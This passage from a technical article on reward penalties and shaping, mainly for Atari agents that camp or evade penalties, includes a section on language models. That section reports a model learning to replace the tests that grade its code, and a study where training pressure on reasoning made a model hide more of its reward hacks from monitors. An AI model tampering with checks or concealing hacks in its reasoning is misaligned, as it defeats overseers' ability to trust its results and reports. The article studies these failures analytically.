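| Doing nothing, share of actions | 28.4% | 7.5% |
| Entropy of actions | 1.21 bits | 1.82 bits |
| Episodes with a loop | 41.2% | 4.7% |

Mudireddy and Patibandla first tried much larger penalties. Returns became highly negative and training collapsed, so they cut the penalties to about a tenth of their original size. For comparison, stepping on a new tile earned a reward of 1.

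As well as adding penalties, Mudireddy and Patibandla removed the Start and Select buttons, which open menus. The missing presses alone can't account for the rise in movement, because if you drop every press of B, Start and Select from the earlier figures, movement makes up 31 per cent of what remains. But removing the buttons may also have changed what the agents learned, since an agent stuck in a menu can't walk anywhere. Nobody trained an agent with the buttons removed and no penalties, so the effect of the penalties on their own is unknown.

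The entropy figures also seem inconsistent with the action shares. Before the change, A made up 32.1 per cent of actions, doing nothing 28.4 per cent and movement 27.2 per cent. However the remaining actions were divided, these shares imply an entropy of at least 1.92 bits, above both reported values. The figure of 1.21 might be an average over short stretches of training in which the agent favoured different buttons. The shares are easier to interpret than the entropy.

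The fall in loops is large, but loops were defined by nearly the same behaviour that the penalties targeted. An episode counted as a loop if the agent visited one position more than 10 times or set off the pattern detector more than 20 times. Some of those loops came from the reward, which gave 0.2 for each unit of distance moved and so encouraged the agent to pace between two tiles. The trained agents left the house in about 65 per cent of episodes, reached the grass in about 60 per cent and won about half of their battles. Mudireddy and Patibandla give no success rates for agents without the penalties, so it isn't clear that fewer loops meant more progress.

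In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) compared training language-model agents with and without a penalty on destructive commands in a set of computer tasks, while keeping the reward for finishing the task. The penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and the success rate stayed about as low as before. They recommend penalising specific actions that a program can check, keeping the task reward as the main signal, and pairing each penalty with a credit for the right action. They also show the agent a few examples of the right action early in training. By that standard, a penalty per shot is incomplete, because it discourages shooting without helping the agent learn to play the rest of the level.

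### Putting the penalty into the training code

The program should subtract the penalty after clipping the reward. If it subtracts 0.05 from a 100-point hit and then clips, the result is still 1, so the agent is penalised only for shots that miss. If the program uses the sign of the reward instead of clipping, every miss gets a reward of -1, which is the mistake that stopped learning in Space Fortress. For an agent that learns from unclipped scores, the penalty has to be in game points. The camper in the invented game earns 5 points per shot without clipping, so a penalty of 0.05 would make no difference to it.

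With sticky actions, it is simpler to penalise the action the agent chose than the one the console executed, and the agent controls only its choice. With a frame skip of 4, it hardly matters which one is penalised, because the console ignores a new action on all four frames only 0.4 per cent of the time, and a change of action arrives a third of a frame late on average. Without frame skipping, the console ignores one change in four, so penalising executed actions would often penalise an agent that has just stopped firing for a shot it didn't choose. Reporting how much the agent actually fired requires logging the executed actions as well.

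Penalties that depend on past actions need one more change, because the agent can't see its own history. Atari agents usually receive the last four screens, which cover about a fifth of a second. The same four screens might follow 2 presses of the fire button or 50. Under a repeat penalty, the agent would then lose no points for firing in one case and many in the other. Since it couldn't tell the two cases apart, it could only learn the average penalty.

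The simplest remedy is to give the network the current streak length, or a list of recent actions, as an extra input. For a pattern penalty, the list must be as long as the penalty's window. A network with its own memory can also work, as in Space Fortress, where the required quarter-second gap is longer than four screens can cover. Agarwal and colleagues compared two otherwise identical agents on the easier version of the game. The one with memory averaged 2,732 points, and the one without averaged 2,172.

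A penalty on revisiting places requires the agent to have a record of where it has been. Mudireddy and Patibandla added a map of visited tiles to the screen image and tested this change separately. Over 300,000 steps, the average number of different positions the agent reached per episode rose from 34.2 to 48.1, and the share of the first town it explored from 12 to 41 per cent. Their agents had no such record of button presses, although the streak penalties depended on those presses.

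Most of the tools for testing this on Atari already exist. *HackAtari* lets a researcher replace a game's reward function, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest using this to train, for example, a pacifist agent. One could train the same agent on Kangaroo with no penalty per punch, and then with penalties below, inside and above the calculated range, repeating the training several times at each setting. One would then compare how often the agent reaches the young kangaroo rather than how often it punches, because any large enough penalty will reduce punching.

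## How action penalties fail

An action penalty can sharply reduce firing without bringing the agent any closer to finishing a level. The penalty lowers the reward for one way of playing, and training then pushes the agent toward whichever policy gets the most reward overall. That may be the policy the designer wanted, but it may also be standing still and firing less, or the old routine with a small change that avoids the penalty.

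### Standing still without shooting

The closest thing to an Atari test of a penalty per shot comes from Riverraid, where Pan and colleagues trained agents on what they call a "pacifist run". They rewarded the agents for keeping the plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score only afterwards, as the true reward.

Agents with larger networks usually steered better. They fired less often than agents with smaller networks but survived much longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints along the river in Riverraid. A reward that discouraged shooting therefore mostly helped agents score. This depends on the game, because in Space Invaders every point comes from a shot, so an agent that never fired would score nothing.

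Some of the agents found a simulator bug that halted the plane at the beginning of the level. The simulation kept running, so the agent collected its survival reward without having to shoot or steer. If the plane is safe there, no policy can do better under this training reward, which is highest when the plane survives to the end without firing. Pan and colleagues don't say how many agents did this.

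The experiment is limited evidence on whether action penalties stop an agent from standing still and shooting, because its agents trained on survival instead of the score and there was no matching group that could shoot without a penalty. The survival reward also explains why halting the plane earned so much. If the reward were the game score minus a penalty per shot, a halted plane would earn 0, and any policy that scored more points than it lost in penalties would do better.

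In the invented shooting game, a bonus of 0.01 per step for staying alive is enough to cause the same problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays somewhere safe and does nothing has a return of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. An agent that plays through the levels collects the same bonus plus a clipped reward of 1 per level, but it sometimes dies. If the deaths come at the end of a crossing, doing nothing has the higher return once more than half of the crossings are fatal, even without a penalty for shooting.

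In the logs, a halted plane would appear as long episodes with no shots and a score that has stopped rising. Someone who counted only shots would rank these agents as the best. The plane's position on the screen wouldn't show that it had halted either, since the game scrolls.

Developers can catch the simpler cases before training by calculating the return an agent would get under the new reward for doing nothing. This check might have missed the Riverraid bug, which may take particular button presses to trigger. Ending the episode after a long stretch without reward also helps, provided that the rule is based on the game score. A survival bonus adds reward on every step, so a rule based on the training reward would never end the episode.

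### A penalty that is too small

Pan and colleagues ran a second Riverraid experiment, this time with a penalty on jerky movement. The true reward favoured staying alive for as many frames as possible while moving smoothly. The training reward had the same two parts but penalised jerky movement too weakly. Both rewards rose at first, but with longer training the true reward fell while the training reward kept rising.

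A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a jerk should cost as much as 5 frames of survival but the training reward charges only 1. A dodge that buys 3 extra frames with one jerk then gains 2 in the training reward and loses 2 in the true one. More generally, if each jerk buys x frames, the agent learns something harmful whenever

training cost of a jerk < x < true cost of a jerk

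A beginner that keeps crashing into the river bank has bigger gains available, perhaps hundreds of frames for a few turns of the joystick. These gains raise both rewards. Once the agent has used them up, only the harmful ones remain. Pan and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it fits the order of events.

The summary table in the same paper lists no misalignment for either Riverraid reward, which seems to contradict the falling curve. The most likely explanation is that the table records the effect of larger networks, since the experiments mainly varied network size, whereas the true reward fell with longer training. The table also describes the objective slightly differently, as scoring points with smooth movement, so the two results may not concern exactly the same reward.

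Anyone who checks a penalty early in training could therefore conclude that it works. Saving copies of the agent throughout the run and measuring each one against the intended objective helps avoid this mistake. If the score on that objective falls while the training reward rises, an earlier copy is the better agent, and the next run needs a larger penalty.

### Excess caution

A penalty that is too large can stop the agent from fighting at all. Mukherji, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning*, trained DQN agents on a small grid with a base for each side and mountains that block both movement and bullets. A side wins by reaching the enemy base or shooting all its opponents, and each agent carries three bullets. The final rewards were:

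| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning | +250 |
| Losing | −250 |
| Shooting an opponent | +400 |
| Getting shot | −200 (at first −400) |
| Illegal or unsafe move | −200 |
| Firing without ammunition | −10 (at first larger) |
| Any valid action | −2 |

With the original penalty of 400 for getting shot, the agent learned to hide behind the mountains instead of trying to win. Halving the penalty to 200 produced a policy that Mukherji and colleagues call more balanced.

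The likely reason is the size of the penalty for getting shot. At 400, it was larger than the penalty for losing the game, so an agent that expected to lose a gunfight did better by hiding and letting the opponent walk into its base. At 200, it was smaller than the penalty for losing. (If a fatal shot also counts as a loss, the two penalties add up and hiding still has an advantage, but only half as large.) The lower penalty also made riskier duels worth fighting: counting only the rewards for shooting and getting shot, an agent had to win more than half the time at 400, but only more than a third of the time at 200.

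The penalty for firing without ammunition is an action penalty in the strict sense, unlike the penalty for getting shot, which depends on an event in the game. It failed in a similar way. When the penalty for firing without ammunition was higher, the agent avoided shooting altogether, even when it had bullets left.

An agent could avoid the penalty by stopping after three shots, but this agent's input didn't include its remaining ammunition. Its seven inputs were the positions of the agent, the opponent and the nearest bullet, and the number of enemy bullets in the air. If the agent couldn't tell a loaded gun from an empty one, it could only learn the average value of trying to shoot. Suppose the gun was empty on half its attempts and one loaded shot in ten hit the opponent. Each attempt would then earn 0.5 × 0.1 × 400 = 20 points on average and lose half the penalty, so with any penalty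 above 40 the agent would do best never to shoot. The Doom agents that couldn't recognise enemies had a similar problem.

Mukherji and colleagues found both problems by reading traces of which game rules applied at each step. They mention the problems briefly, as examples of why such traces are useful, and give no win rates for the different penalties. The evidence is therefore thin, and it comes from a grid game far simpler than any Atari game.

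The problem could be worse in an Atari game because the penalty applies before the agent has learned to aim. If 5 per cent of a new agent's shots earn a reward of 1 and every shot is penalised by 0.1, firing loses 0.05 per shot on average, and the agent soon stops. After that it fires only through random actions. If these make up 5 per cent of its actions and half of them press the button, it fires about once every 40 steps and gets very little practice at aiming. The Space Invaders agents that sprayed shots halfway through training and aimed by the end might never have learned to aim under such a penalty.

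The signs of an over-cautious agent are fewer shots, fewer deaths, longer episodes, and a number of finished levels that stays at zero or drops. The first thing to try is lowering the penalty, as Mudireddy and Patibandla had to do in Pokémon Red after training collapsed. It may also help to start the penalty at zero and raise it once the agent scores regularly. But if the agent lacks information it needs to tell a good shot from a bad one, no penalty schedule will help, and the designer has to supply that information. In the grid game, this would mean adding the ammunition count to the input.

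### Getting round the penalty

A camper can also avoid the penalty and keep camping. Suppose a repeat penalty in the invented game starts at the fourth identical press. An agent that fires on every step soon builds up a large penalty, but one that repeats a cycle of three shots and one sideways tap of the joystick is never penalised. It loses a quarter of its shots, so its clipped reward drops from 0.05 per step to 0.0375, which is still 7.5 times the 0.005 from playing through. In a corner, it can tap towards the wall and stay where it is.

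An even easier way is to alternate between two of the nine actions that press the fire button. The streak never exceeds one, and the agent loses no shots.

| Behaviour | Charge paid | Reward per step before the charge | Actions that fire | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same firing action on every step | Grows with the streak | 0.05 | 100% | 0 |
| Three shots, then a sideways tap | None | 0.0375 | 75% | 0.81 |
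| Two firing actions in turn | None | 0.05 | 100% | 1 |

Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because the second and third campers never incur it. A penalty can reduce a camper's total reward by no more than the camper would lose by switching to the best behaviour that avoids the penalty.

A stricter rule could treat all nine firing actions as the same and penalise the second one in a row. The camper could still fire on every other step and earn 0.025, five times as much as the play-through. To bring that down to 0.005, the rule would have to limit the camper to one shot in ten steps. This would also limit an agent that plays through to 20 shots per level, the same point at which a penalty per shot stops working. In a game like Beam Rider, where a press has no effect while a shot is in flight, a camper could skip many presses without losing any shots.

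No published Atari experiment has shown an agent learning to avoid a penalty this way, so the argument relies on arithmetic. But it would not take much learning. The Seaquest agents alternated between two firing diagonals even without a penalty, so a repeat penalty would not have reduced their reward. Pausing after exactly three shots is harder because the agent has to know how long its streak is. Adding the streak length to the input makes the penalty easier to learn, but it also helps the agent stop just before the penalty applies.

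Evasion can look like success if the logs contain only the quantity that the penalty targets, because long streaks disappear and action entropy rises from 0 to 0.81 or 1 bit. A histogram of streak lengths is more informative, because an agent that has learned the rule will have many streaks of exactly three and almost none of four. The matching share described earlier also detects both routines, since M(4) is 1 for the camper that taps sideways and M(2) is 1 for the one that alternates. The best check is whether the sources of the score have changed. If nearly all the points still come from the same enemies in the same corner, the penalty has changed only the button presses.

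A position penalty based only on the last step has the same weakness, but one based on visit counts is harder to evade. If the penalty grows with the square root of the visits to a cell over the last 200 steps, an agent camping in one cell receives a penalty of about 14 units per step. Spreading its time evenly over four cells only halves the penalty, and reducing it to a tenth takes 100 cells. An agent that spreads out this much is no longer camping, but it may have switched to a farming loop like the one in Bank Heist. To detect that, the visit count has to cover more than one lap.

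### Charging good play

The same repeat penalty that a camper avoids without losing any reward can be large for an agent that plays properly. For example, the penalty might start at 0.01 after the third repetition and grow by 0.01 with each further one. An agent that makes 15 decisions a second and holds the joystick in one direction for a second would then lose 0.01 + 0.02 + … + 0.12 = 0.78. One walk across the screen would therefore cancel over three quarters of the clipped reward for a hit.

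Some games, such as Space Invaders, also require sustained fire. A penalty on repetition would have pushed the best Kung-Fu Master program away from its very successful crouching punch.

A charge per shot is more selective, but it still discourages useful shots. With rewards clipped to 1, a shot with probability h of scoring is worth taking only if h is greater than the charge c, ignoring the short delay before it lands. At c = 0.05, the agent should give up every shot with less than a 1 in 20 chance of scoring. That would remove some wasteful firing, but also long shots at distant targets. Because of clipping, the agent can't tell if one of those targets is worth many times more than the others. Shots that clear a path or destroy something dangerous may score nothing themselves, so the agent has reason to fire them only if it has learned what they lead to, and early in training it hasn't.

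The designer can easily measure this kind of harm before training by running the penalty code over recordings of a person or script playing as intended and adding up the penalties. If the penalty takes more from good play than from camping for each point earned, it favours camping. After training, a fall in both camping and levels finished, compared with an agent trained without the penalty, is a sign of this harm.

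### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

It would be convenient to have a kind of penalty that could never harm good play. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a type of added reward with almost that guarantee. The designer gives every situation s in the game a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to the next situation s′, the added reward is

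F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Rewards of this form are called potential-based shaping, and they never change which policies are best.

The proof is short. Over a whole run that starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first remains. The return of every policy that starts in s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of the policies stays the same.

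Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the theorem with a bicycle. The rider loses 1 point per step and gets 100 at the goal, with no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the rider can gain points forever by going in circles. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle circled near its starting point. The potential-based version also takes away 3 points for a step back, so one step forward and one back lose 2 points in total, as they did before the designer added anything.

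With discounting, a potential can look like a position penalty. Suppose the corner where an agent camps has a potential of 10, everywhere else has 0, and γ is 0.99. Each step spent in the corner then gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1. But entering the corner gave 9.9, and the later penalties, discounted back to the moment of entry, add up to −9.9, so the agent's return is the same as it would be without the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that a cycle earns no shaping reward, since single steps can earn some even though the total over a run is fixed.

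Because Atari games end, the potential should also be 0 in every situation that ends the game. Otherwise the sum has a term left over, and the agent may gain or lose by finishing in one situation instead of another.

This guarantee doesn't help a designer whose agent camps because camping is the best policy under the training reward. In the clipped version of the invented game, the camper has a return of 5.0 and the play-through has 0.155. Potential-based shaping shifts both returns by the same amount, so the gap stays at about 4.85. A penalty that puts the play-through ahead has to change the best policy, so it can't be potential-based.

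*Robusta* (2021) sets out the second half of the theorem in full. For any added reward that is not potential-based, there is some game in which no policy that is best under the new reward was best under the old one. A penalty per shot may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular game, but its form alone can't guarantee this, so the designer has to check the game at hand.

Later researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to rewards that depend on actions, but their methods don't help here either. One method makes the potential depend on the action as well as the situation. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) points out that the agent must then add the potential back when it chooses an action, so the potential can't discourage firing in the long run. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another method, which converts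 almost any added reward into a potential-based one, and a later finding that this conversion can change the best policy. The researchers who found this proposed shrinking the added reward during training until it disappears. But if camping was the best policy before the penalty was added, it will be the best policy again once the penalty is gone.

Shaping can still help when a better policy exists but the agent hasn't found it, because then the best policy doesn't need to change.

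### Penalties on language models

Recent experiments on language models have tested penalties for reward hacking more directly than any Atari study. In one benchmark, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests used to grade its answers. Without any countermeasure, the model cheated on about 79 per cent of problems. A penalty guided by a perfect detector cut this to almost nothing, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. When the researchers made the detector wrong 10 per cent of the time, one of the three runs learned to cheat anyway. Cheating answers earned 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, so they averaged 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer. The same arithmetic applies to an Atari penalty that misses some of a camper's shots. The researchers could check directly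 whether an answer was a cheat. An Atari designer can count button presses perfectly but has to choose which ones to count, and this is difficult because a shot may belong to camping or to good play.

A Google safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of putting direct pressure on a model's written reasoning during training. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often. Similarly, when a camper breaks up its streaks and goes on shooting, the visible sign becomes rarer but the behaviour continues.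 However, the pressure made the model's reasoning less useful for spotting hacks, whereas the designer of an Atari agent can still see its position, shots and points in the log however it responds to the penalty.

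## Remedies that change the reward, the search or the game

A penalty on punching would make punching monkeys less rewarding for the Kangaroo agents, but it wouldn't teach them to use the ladder. Other remedies act on the cause of the camping. A designer can reward the climb, stop hiding large rewards from the agent, help it discover what is at the top, or change the game so that it can't stay in one place. The choice depends on the cause, because a better search won't help an agent that has correctly learned that camping earns the most reward.

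### Paying for progress

Delfosse and colleagues gave their Kangaroo agent an extra reward on top of the score. They describe it as based on the distance between the mother and her young, but their code pays for movement along the route she has to take, which zigzags up the screen:

extra reward = (pixels moved in the right direction for this floor) + (pixels moved up) / 5

The agent gets extra reward for walking right on the lowest floor, left on the next, and so on. Walking the wrong way or climbing down brings a penalty equal to the reward for the opposite movement. The extra reward is 0 just after a crash, presumably so that being moved back after losing a life doesn't count as a huge step in the wrong direction.

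The object-based agents averaged 4,050 points with the extra reward and 2,777 without it, while a human reference player scored 3,035. Only the agents with the extra reward finished the level. None of these agents trained on clipped rewards, so clipping can't explain why the others failed to finish.

Besides adding the extra reward, Delfosse and colleagues removed 10 of the 18 actions, including eight of the nine that throw a punch, and simplified the list of objects the agent received. The agent could still punch, but not while pushing the joystick. Some of the improvement may come from these other changes.

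A reward for progress can create a new farming loop. This one passes the round-trip test from the section on penalties only if each floor has a single way up. With ladders at both ends, an agent could climb on the right, walk left, climb down and walk right again, earning reward on both floors every lap.

Discounting adds a second problem. If h is the agent's progress along the route, rewarding each change in h gives the same discounted return, apart from a constant, as a reward of (1 − γ)·h on every step. When γ is 0.99, the agent in effect receives 1 per cent of its current progress on every step. It could therefore gain by waiting just short of the goal if reaching the goal sends it back to the start.

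In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags on the way downhill. Delfosse and colleagues first based an extra reward on the horizontal distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. The final agents averaged −6,530 points, compared with −23,004 without the extra rewards and −4,336 for a human.

### Rewards written by a language model

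Writing such a reward takes someone who knows the game. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) gave part of the job to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it Kangaroo's manual and a description of the available data, and it proposed four skills with a reward function for each. The researchers edited all of them before training.

| Skill | GPT-4o's reward | Reward used in training |
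|---|---|---|
| Climbing | +0.1 for every step that ends higher up | Change in height, within limits; a penalty below the first floor; 0 after a crash |
| Collecting fruit | +0.5 for a fruit, +0.2 for being at the bell | +1 for a fruit |
| Avoiding obstacles | −1 for a collision | +1 for killing a monkey, −1 for losing a life |
| Reaching the young kangaroo | A separate reward | Merged into climbing |

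Two of the original functions could reward the behaviour they are meant to prevent. The climbing reward subtracts nothing when the agent descends, so an agent could go up and down the same ladder forever. The bell reward applies on every step the agent spends at the bell, so an agent could camp there without shooting. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing there is worth 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, as much as collecting 40 fruits at once. Nobody trained an agent on the unedited functions, so we don't know whether one would have found these loopholes.

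Emunds and colleagues used the edited rewards to train a system called NEXUS. It trains a separate network for each skill, and a higher-level policy selects which network controls the player at every step. That policy can be a learned network, a fixed set of readable rules, or rules that narrow the choice for a network. They trained each version six times on a reimplementation of Kangaroo, with 200 million frames per run, and compared the three versions with PPO and with PQN, a recent relative of DQN.

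| Agent | Score | Share of the climb completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 550 | 33% |
| PQN | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, learned choice of skill | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, fixed rules | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, rules and learned choice | 909 | 86% |

The agents that climbed furthest did not score the most points, so someone choosing by score alone would pick the wrong version for climbing.

Emunds and colleagues also combined the rewards into a single training reward for PQN, using equal weights, weights chosen by a language model, or rules that switched between the rewards. All three performed far worse than NEXUS. The agents learned one skill but failed to coordinate it with the others.

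In an earlier test on Seaquest, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on a reward function written by ChatGPT, and the agents learned from it. The function gives 0.1 for collecting a diver and 0.05 for destroying an enemy, so an agent that can hit more than two enemies in the time it takes to fetch a diver still does better by shooting. When the submarine has almost no air left, the agent loses 0.15 on every step, which gives it a strong reason to surface, but possibly also a reason to lose the life quickly.

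### Keeping the size of rewards

If clipping makes camping the best policy, the designer can keep the real rewards and deal with their size in another way. Pohlen and colleagues, whose agent did so well at Bowling, compress the value estimates instead of the rewards. Leaving out a small correction term, the function for positive values is

h(z) = √(z + 1) − 1

To update an estimate, the program undoes the compression on the estimate for the next situation, adds the full reward, and compresses the result again:

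target = h(r + γ·h⁻¹(best estimate for the next situation))

The function applies to values, which matters because compressing rewards instead can change which strategy comes out ahead. In the invented shooting game with a discount factor of 0.99, the function turns the camper's return of 500 into 21.4 and the play-through's 774 into 26.8, so the play-through stays ahead. Compressing the rewards would reverse the order. A 100-point hit would count for 9.05 and the 5,000-point bonus for 69.7, so the camper would earn 0.45 per step and the play-through 0.35.

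Pop-Art, the method van Hasselt and colleagues used in Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot, doesn't bend the scale at all. It keeps a running average μ and spread σ of the targets, and the network learns to predict

(target − μ) / σ

Whenever μ and σ change, the program adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in game points stay the same. The network always works with numbers of a convenient size, and the method preserves the full difference in value between a ghost and a pellet. The final score can still drop, as it did in Time Pilot.

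Simply removing clipping is riskier. Delfosse and colleagues trained the same kind of PPO network with clipping on an older version of the environments and without it on the current version. In Bowling, the agents without clipping scored 102 points, against 51 with clipping. They did worse in Kangaroo, averaging 790 against 13,297, and in Asterix, averaging 2,127 against 10,433. The versions also differ in frame skip and sticky actions, so clipping may not explain the gaps. But removing clipping didn't get the Kangaroo agents to finish the level.

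### Searching from where the agent left off

Restoring the size of a reward is no use if the agent has never received it. Random actions almost never brought the Seaquest submarine to the surface, partly because each new attempt began from scratch. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) introduced in *First return, then explore*, lets each attempt start where an earlier one ended. The program keeps an archive of situations it has reached and repeats five steps:

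1. Pick an entry from the archive, with a preference for those it has seen least often.
2. Restore the emulator to the saved state, which takes no play at all.
3. Take 100 random actions from there. Each one repeats the previous action with a probability of 95 per cent, so the player keeps going in one direction for a while.
4. Shrink every screen to a coarse grey image, so that similar screens fall into the same "cell".
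5. Save any new cell. If the cell is already in the archive, replace its entry when the new route scored more or was shorter.

If one attempt gets the submarine a third of the way up, a later attempt can start from there, so the agent no longer has to make all ten upward moves in a single attempt.

The result is a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves identically each time. So in a second stage, a network learns from the best routes of ten searches, with sticky actions switched on. The next table compares its average scores with the best earlier results under similar test conditions.

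| Game | Best earlier agent | Average human | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 69 | 160 | 260 |
| Centipede | 10,166 | 12,017 | 1,422,628 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 69,571 | 95,756 |

The gains came from more than better search. Ecoffet and colleagues also scaled rewards to fit each game instead of clipping them, which they say overemphasises small rewards, and they used a discount factor of 0.999 in the second stage. In Bowling, where clipping misled earlier agents, the new scale may have mattered more than the search.

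For most games, the search took 2 billion frames and the second stage took 10 billion. Together, that is more than six years of continuous play, compared with 39 days for the looping agents that Toromanoff and colleagues trained.

Go-Explore wasn't designed to prevent camping, and it wouldn't do so where camping earns the most points, because its archive keeps the higher-scoring routes and its second stage also trains for points. In Centipede, it scored 1.4 million points, over a hundred times what an agent gets by holding up-right-and-fire. It was therefore doing much more than holding those buttons, though it could still have spent most of the game in one corner.

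### Learning the skills first

The basic form of Go-Explore needs no knowledge of the game, but it needs a great deal of play. A team that knows the game can get by with less play by teaching the agent the necessary skills before it plays for points. Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*. An option is a skill, such as climbing or dodging, that a higher-level policy can call on.

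The method begins by training each skill separately with PPO in a modified game. For climbing in Kangaroo, the agent received 20 points of reward at certain positions on the way up. The researchers removed the coconuts and, when the player lost a life, let it continue from the last floor it had reached. Other skills included fighting monkeys and avoiding coconuts.

Next, a set of logical rules decides which skill to use, based on a list of the objects on the screen. A new network, which sees only the screen, learns alongside the rules. Each action comes from a weighted mixture of the two:

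policy = β · (rules and skills) + (1 − β) · (new network)

Other rules help set β. In Kangaroo, they favour the prepared skills when time is short or nothing is nearby, and the network when something is close and there is plenty of time. For DQN and C51, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns, the team used a simpler procedure in which the rules and skills played the game and the network learned from recordings of that play.

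In the last stage, the rules and skills disappear and the network continues training by itself on ordinary play. Ye and colleagues measured how often agents reached each floor before this last stage, in 30 games per agent:

| Agent | Second floor | Third floor | Fourth floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, DQN and C51 without preparation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules and skills alone | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| PPO network with rules and skills | 100% | 60% | 50% |
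| DQN after pretraining | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C51 after pretraining | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary agents stayed in a corner, attacked enemies and never reached the third floor. A PPO agent that received a list of the objects' locations as well as the screen didn't reach it either.

The scores help explain why Kangaroo agents don't climb. Ordinary DQN averaged 14,822 points without leaving the ground floor. Pretrained DQN averaged 114,665, so in this version of the game climbing can earn nearly eight times as much as camping. But pretrained C51 also reached the top every time and averaged only 8,193, while the C51 agent that camped averaged 13,854. Climbing apparently scores higher only once the agent is good at it. An agent that has just discovered the ladder would score less by using it, which may be why both poor exploration and the game's rewards have looked like the cause.

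The last stage supports this reading. After pretraining, the PPO network averaged 2,754 points by itself. Training on the game's own reward could then have led it back to punching monkeys, which earned ordinary PPO 14,592, but it reached 131,842, far more than any camping agent. Ye and colleagues report which floors agents reached only before the last stage, but it is hard to see how the network could have scored that much from the corner.

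Their version of Kangaroo restarts the first level after the agent finishes it, so these agents could repeat a level they had mastered. In the full game, later levels might reduce the advantage.

In Donkey Kong, another climbing game, the full method raised PPO's average score from 4,536 to 216,793, though results varied widely between runs. The gain in Seaquest was smaller. The network scored 1,802 after pretraining, below ordinary PPO's 3,247, and 4,759 after the last stage. Ye and colleagues suspect that their rules or skills for Seaquest were poor. They also warn that bad rules could fix an agent on a flawed plan that is hard to undo with later training.

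### Asking people which play is better

Sometimes the designer can recognise good play but can't write a formula for it. A network can then learn the reward from people's comparisons of clips, as in the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. Suppose the network's rewards for clip A add up to R(A), and those for clip B to R(B). The usual model turns these totals into a probability that a person prefers A:

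P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A's total is 1 higher, the probability is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities match people's choices.

The main weakness is that an agent can exploit the learned reward once the reward network stops learning, as the frozen networks showed. Continued comparisons counter this because people see the agent's latest tricks and rate them lower. However, someone has to keep labelling for as long as the agent learns.

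Camping is also hard to spot in a short clip, because for a second or two a camper hitting an enemy looks much like a good player doing the same. The problem is that the camper stays there for ten minutes. Longer clips, or a small map of where the player has been, would give people a better chance of noticing it.

Another approach is to reduce the learned reward where it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) does this wherever several value estimates disagree or the people giving feedback do. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in small grid worlds with simulated annotators. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is greatest, which may well not hold for an agent that stays in one corner. The value estimates for that corner will probably agree after thousands of visits.

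### Changing the rules of the game

Toromanoff and colleagues ended episodes after a long stretch without reward, but that doesn't stop a camper that keeps scoring. In the invented game, the camper hits something about every 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, while the play-through waits 13 seconds for each bonus, so a stricter limit of ten seconds would cut off the play-through and mostly spare the camper.

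A better rule depends on where the agent has been. One version of Go-Explore, which plays its way back to old situations instead of restoring them, ends an episode when the agent explores for 1,000 steps without finding a new cell. For this version, Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by the player's room and position, among other things. They added the rule to save training time, but it would also stop an agent that stands still and shoots after about 67 seconds.

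Even so, ending episodes early may barely reduce the agent's incentive to camp. With a discount factor of 0.99, ending the episode after 1,000 steps lowers the camper's clipped return at the start from 5 to 4.9998. A limit of 100 steps lowers it to about 3.2, still about 20 times the play-through's 0.155. Early endings save training time that the agent would have spent in the corner and return it to the start more often. That helps if the problem is search, but it doesn't make playing through more rewarding than camping.

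Changing the enemies or the level can remove the camping spot. One modification Ye and colleagues used to train the fighting skill moves the kangaroo to a random place each time she defeats a monkey. An agent can't camp under that rule, but nobody has tested it as a remedy for camping.

Removing the easy points altogether works only if the agent can reach another source of reward. Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO learned nothing useful in a version of Seaquest without enemies, because the only remaining reward required collecting six divers first. The peaceful version of Kangaroo had the same problem until some games began on a higher floor.

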